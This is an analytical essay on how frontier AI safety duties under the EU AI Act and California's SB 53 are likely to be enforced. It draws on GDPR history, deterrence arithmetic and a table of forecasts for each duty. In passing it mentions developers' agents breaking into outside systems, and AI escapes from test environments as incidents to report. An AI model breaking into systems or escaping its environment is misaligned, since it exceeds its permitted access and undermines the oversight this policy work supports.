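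Staff numbers have the weakest support as a predictor, because the Spanish and Dutch authorities had similar workloads per employee but very different enforcement records. An authority can do little without staff, but hiring them does not guarantee that it will act.

Rights that depend on a request also seem to produce few cases. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) counts 4,206 enforcement decisions in the GDPR's first five years, of which 205, or just under 5%, cite the article on erasure. The number is low partly because some companies delete data when asked, but an authority also rarely hears of a refusal unless the person complains.

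Adding the features into a score would be misleading, because one missing feature can make the others ineffective. For example, a large fine does not deter a breach that nobody can detect.

### Patrols and alarms

Several of these features concern who looks for breaches. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses the distinction. In a *police patrol*, Congress examines a sample of agencies' activities on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In a *fire alarm* system, it creates rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse an agency of breaking the law and seek a remedy. Fire alarms let Congress draw on far more observers than it could employ.

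The same distinction applies to regulators and companies. A GDPR complaint about an ignored access request is an alarm. An alarm is of little use if the people affected cannot notice the problem, as was the case with New York's hiring law.

Regulators' proactive checks can fail too. Europe's joint review of access requests relied mostly on companies' own accounts, and New York City checked only employers that had already published an audit.

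The AI laws give few parties a way to alert authorities to a problem. Downstream providers, the EU's scientific panel and employees can do so, but none of them can make an authority open a case. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on authorities checking compliance themselves, which is more practical here than under the GDPR because the AI laws bind so few companies. If ten large developers each sent a state four summaries of internal risks a year, officials would have 40 documents to read, whereas Europe's data protection authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year.

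Officials who rely only on developers' documents will learn only what developers choose to disclose. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a theoretical model of AI regulation, treats a company's own documentation and outsiders' capacity to check it as separate quantities, so more documentation does not necessarily mean more verification.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the choice facing the AI Office before its powers began. It could ask every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it was meeting its commitments, or wait for a specific failure. The only set of requests known so far followed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which looks more like waiting for a failure. The Office may lack the staff to do much more. Christoph calls the unit for the riskiest models small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation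 of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### When a penalty deters

Economists have long treated compliance as partly a matter of cost. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* starts from the observation that nobody can take obedience to the law for granted. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the usual first approximation: the expected penalty is the probability of punishment times its size. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected penalty of $100.

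Consider a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue that skips a required risk assessment. Suppose the European Commission has a 5% chance of catching it and imposing the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. California has a 50% chance of imposing its maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The expected penalties are

0.05 × 0.03 × $30 billion = $45 million

0.50 × $1 million = $0.5 million

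California is ten times as likely to punish the developer, but its expected penalty is $0.5 million rather than $45 million, or 90 times smaller. A company of this size takes in the smaller amount in about nine minutes and the larger in about 13 hours. Even if punishment were certain, the California penalty would be only $1 million, unless a court counted the conduct as many separate violations.

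The European figure may be too high, because companies can delay payment. Zhou reports that Ireland had collected only about 0.6% of its GDPR fines by December 2024, because a company there does not have to pay a fine while it appeals. AI Act fines follow a different procedure, so the delay may be shorter. If payment took five years and the developer discounted future costs at 8% a year, the expected $45 million would shrink to about $31 million.

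Where the fine is too small, publicity has to supply the rest. Breaking the duty does not pay if

*p* × *F* + *v* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* its size, *v* the chance that the public learns of the breach, *L* what the developer would then lose in business, staff and reputation, and *G* what it gains by breaking the duty. Suppose that *G* is $20 million, which is less than six hours' revenue. The expected European fine already exceeds that. The Californian penalty leaves $19.5 million for publicity to supply.

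A missing document might have a 90% chance of being discovered, so a loss of about $22 million would be enough to deter the breach. For a skipped internal test with a 5% chance of discovery, the loss would have to be $390 million. Publicity can therefore make up for a weak penalty, but mainly where outsiders can already check compliance.

Customers could impose some of that loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which companies build products on a developer's AI system and bear some of the cost when it proves unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer system, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally strengthens that reason. In practice, customers can reward safety only if they can tell which system is safer. Market pressure is also weaker when the people at risk buy nothing from the developer.

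A low penalty ceiling also gives a developer that already expects the maximum for a violation little reason not to make that violation worse. Stigler points out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. California's ceiling is the same for a late report as for releasing a dangerous model without the promised safeguards.

Repetition helps the enforcer. If each breach has a chance *p* of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of *n* breaches is

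1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each false quarterly risk summary had a 5% chance of being detected, a developer that falsified its summaries for three years would have a 46% chance of being caught at least once. Recurring duties are therefore harder to evade for long than one-time duties.

### Forecasts for the main AI duties

The features suggest different outcomes for different duties. Here, a duty to publish or file a document counts as honoured if the document exists and covers the required topics, whether or not the company acts on it.

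| Duty | Forecast | Main reason | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Honoured | Few companies owe one, and anyone can see that it is missing | A large developer goes six months without one and no authority acts |
| Follow the framework | Selectively enforced | The company writes it, interprets it and holds the evidence | Authorities check several developers without waiting for a scandal |
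| Publish a model report | Honoured | A release draws attention to a missing report | More than one in ten new frontier models appears without one |
| Send states summaries of internal risks | Honoured | The state knows who owes a summary and when | An official review finds repeated gaps |
| Report serious incidents | Selectively enforced | Developers judge what counts, and outsiders learn of few incidents | Inspected logs match the reports, including for incidents no outsider knew of |
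| Keep models secure | Honoured | Theft also harms the developer | Outside tests find most developers below their own stated standard |
| Publish a training-data summary (EU) | Selectively enforced | Its absence is visible, but detail may expose trade secrets | An independent count finds full summaries for nearly all new models |
| Protect whistleblowers | Dormant | An employee has to risk a career to invoke it | Several employees win cases, or developers change course after protected reports |
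| Hire an outside auditor | Honoured | Six companies made a public promise with a fixed date | A signatory has named no auditor by the end of January 2027 |
| Explain an AI-assisted decision (Article 86) | Dormant | People must ask, and may not know that AI was involved | Many people obtain explanations after December 2027 |

The forecast for security is the least certain of those marked "honoured". Developers want to protect models that cost them a lot to train, but they would not bear all the harm if someone used stolen weights in an attack, so they may protect them less than the public needs. There is also little public evidence of how they protect their models.

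Incident reporting could turn out better than forecast. A developer that expects a victim to speak out has good reason to report first. AI developers may also get better at reporting with practice, as Dutch companies seem to have done with data breaches. Even then, California's narrow definition of a reportable incident would leave out most losses of control.

Whistleblower protection closely resembles a GDPR right because it relies on the individual to act. An employee has to recognise a danger, decide to report it and choose a recipient whom the law covers, then sue if the company retaliates. The protection could be valuable even if few people use it, because a single report might reveal a danger facing millions of people, as Max Schrems's access request revealed Facebook's practices. The forecast that the protection will go unused applies only to employees who have something to report,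 since most staff never will.

The state laws will soon allow a better test of selective enforcement. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If one developer used the same framework in all three states and only one state acted on a breach, the laws or their enforcement would explain the difference, since the company's conduct would be identical.

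### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish an excellent safety framework and then ignore it. Publishing a framework and following it are separate duties, and they differ on almost every feature that predicts compliance. Anyone can download a framework, but to show that a developer broke it, an outsider needs to see the test results, know what the relevant clause means and have a record of what staff decided. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project stalled on the first two.

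Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024) argue in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* that, to prove a violation of the GDPR, an authority need only show that a company trained a model on personal data without an adequate legal basis. They found it much less clear what a regulator would have to prove about a developer's duty to reduce risks under a draft of the AI Act, because the draft relied on companies to define their own standards. The Code of Practice has since made the duties more specific, but developers that follow it still write their own frameworks.

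Regulators may also be lenient with a developer that tried to comply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that official guidance softens even strict duties in practice, because a company that followed the guidance often only has to fix the failure. No system of governance can prevent every failure, so regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. In effect, the duty becomes something like due diligence. This may be fair to a careful developer, but it makes the maximum fine unlikely for a first serious breach of a framework.

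Christoph explains that under the AI Act, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The investigations the Commission is considering could end this way. A precise commitment with a deadline might protect the public sooner than a fine that the company contests for years, but a vague one would have the same weakness as the frameworks.

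Some differences in treatment are official policy. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories of the Code more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. The policy gives developers a reason to sign, and it is sensible to look harder at companies that have explained less. But signing is a poor substitute for evidence of good conduct, since both developers whose agents broke into outside systems last summer had signed.

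Precise frameworks are also easier to enforce than vague ones. If authorities pursue only cases they can prove, they may end up penalising developers that made clear promises and sparing those that promised little. This risk is greater because, as Stigler observed, enforcement agencies justify their budgets by listing the cases they have settled, without measuring how much compliance they achieved. An agency that wants a long list will prefer cases about missing documents to complicated arguments about safeguards.

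### How good a guide is the GDPR?

The eight features fit the cases well partly because they were drawn from those cases. Many other lists would fit equally well, because eight yes-or-no features allow 2^8 = 256 combinations and there are only about a dozen cases. A fair test needs cases that weren't used to draw up the list.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, offers a test of these features. It gives the Commission direct power over a small number of very large platforms, much as the AI Act does over developers. The features would predict early action against well-known companies. Christoph reports that the platforms' duties began in August 2023 and that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these proceedings led to a fine in the first year. The early proceedings support the forecast about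 investigations, but they show little about whether the platforms became safer.

Privacy regulators and company lawyers find the comparison with the GDPR useful. In *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026), Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at Ireland's data protection authority, urged regulators and companies to draw on eight years of GDPR enforcement. Companies are already doing so. In Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025), Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, said that the skills companies developed for the GDPR gave them many of the tools they needed for newer laws. If the same departments handle both the GDPR and the AI Act, they may also carry over habits such as a preference for measures that are easy to document.

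There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison with the GDPR, including the number of companies, the kind of harm, the central enforcer and the speed of politics. In *'General Purpose' AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*, Dipshan considers enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models considerably different from GDPR enforcement.

The strictest AI duties bind perhaps a dozen developers, while the GDPR covers nearly every organisation in Europe, from Google to small shops. Many organisations answer access requests poorly because they don't know the law or haven't trained their staff, but a frontier developer couldn't plausibly offer either excuse. The small number of developers should raise compliance with the duties to publish and file, but it helps less with duties whose breach leaves no public trace. The Digital Markets Act is a closer comparison than the GDPR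 because it covers only seven gatekeepers, yet Meta's first consent screen under that law still broke the rules.

*Rare and severe harm.* Data protection authorities can learn from thousands of similar failures, but a catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never. A developer that neglected its safeguards and ran a 1% risk of disaster each year would still have about a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of compliance. Oversight that responds only after harm occurs would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe, which strengthens the case for routine inspections and for reporting near misses.

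Zhou argues that having a central enforcer for general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office, prevents the inconsistency between national authorities that has troubled the GDPR. This is convincing for differences between countries, but one office can still treat companies differently. Centralisation also removes a safeguard. France could fine Google while Irish cases dragged on, but no national authority can enforce the rules for general-purpose models if the Commission is slow to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the Commission still needs national authorities for some steps, such as coercive measures within a country.

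The older problem remains for AI systems such as credit-scoring software, which national authorities supervise. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, seven months after the deadline for naming the contacts. This slow start makes uneven enforcement more likely and is another reason to expect little from Article 86.

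A government may act against a developer long before a regulator finishes investigating, as the United States did with its export controls on two Anthropic models. Congress could also replace the state laws. The design of a law does little to predict such decisions. Developers may comply mainly because they fear what an angry government could do next. If so, the small size of the fines matters less than the deterrence formula implies. But that fear is unreliable protection because it rises and falls with public attention.

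Events have partly borne out a forecast by Wolff and colleagues, who expected regulators to rely on familiar laws and suggested that the AI Act might become largely "symbolic". One of their reasons was that many of the largest early GDPR fines punished data breaches, which the previous law already covered. Their analysis ended in May 2020, and several later record fines had nothing to do with breaches. American authorities have nevertheless turned to older laws, as predicted. If the Commission opens proceedings under the AI Act, as Stanciuc reports it may do within weeks, Europe will have departed from the prediction sooner than the GDPR's history would suggest.

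### Remedies for the weaker duties

Most proposed remedies supply one or two missing features, so their value depends on which duty is failing.

Outside audits address the problem of companies judging themselves. An auditor with access to test results and internal records could check whether a developer followed its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the auditor must be a third party, because an internal team, even one separate from the product staff, is not independent enough to provide credible assurance. Auditors should also not get so much of their revenue from one client that they fear losing it. Suitable people may be hard to find, since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine.

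The scope of an audit matters as much as who does it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments to external review. The Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. But Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can show that staff completed a risk assessment, but not that the assessment was sound or that the safeguards worked.

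An audit would also be more useful if the auditor had to send its findings to an authority, because a company can otherwise withhold a bad result, as some New York employers did. The White House Accord does not require this.

Default reporting would leave less to the developer's judgement. Developers would, for example, report every escape from a test environment to the authority, whether or not anyone was hurt, and monitoring software could send some of these notices automatically. The proposed FRONTIER Act partly does this by dropping the requirement that someone be injured. The obvious drawback is volume, since European authorities already receive more data breach reports than they can easily examine. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* models the effect of a reporting duty as depending on factors such as its coverage, the timeliness of reports, the regulator's capacity and the sanctions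 for silence, and a broader definition improves only coverage.

Whistleblower protection helps when only insiders can see a breach. California could extend its protection to employees who speak to an outside evaluator or an appointed auditor, which would close the gap that the dismissals at OpenAI exposed. Confidentiality rules for the evaluator could protect trade secrets. This would cost little, but it still relies on a few people being willing to come forward. It would probably work best alongside audits, because an auditor can approach employees instead of waiting for them.

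Lawmakers could also let more outsiders help enforce AI duties. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from very large platforms, and similar access to AI models would allow scrutiny by people the developer did not choose. The EU's AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed and later withdrew, would have helped victims sue by giving them easier access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof. It would be simpler to require the AI Office to answer complaints within a fixed time, as data protection authorities must.

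Better detection achieves little if the penalty is trivial. Suppose that an audit has a 30% chance of finding a given breach, default reporting 30% and a whistleblower 10%, and that the three work independently. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 56%

For the developer with $30 billion in revenue, a 56% chance of the maximum fine means an expected cost of about $500 million in Europe and $0.56 million in California. The true chance of detection would be lower, since a developer that misleads its auditor may also interfere with its reports. California would need either much higher penalties or a rule that makes confirmed breaches public.

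*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines raise investment in safety without public subsidies, but reduce developers' profits and might slow their customers' adoption of AI. The paper assumes perfect enforcement, so it probably overstates both effects.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Some of the law's gaps therefore come from political bargaining, and evidence that a remedy works may not be enough to get it adopted. But OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack suggests that incidents can change the bargaining.
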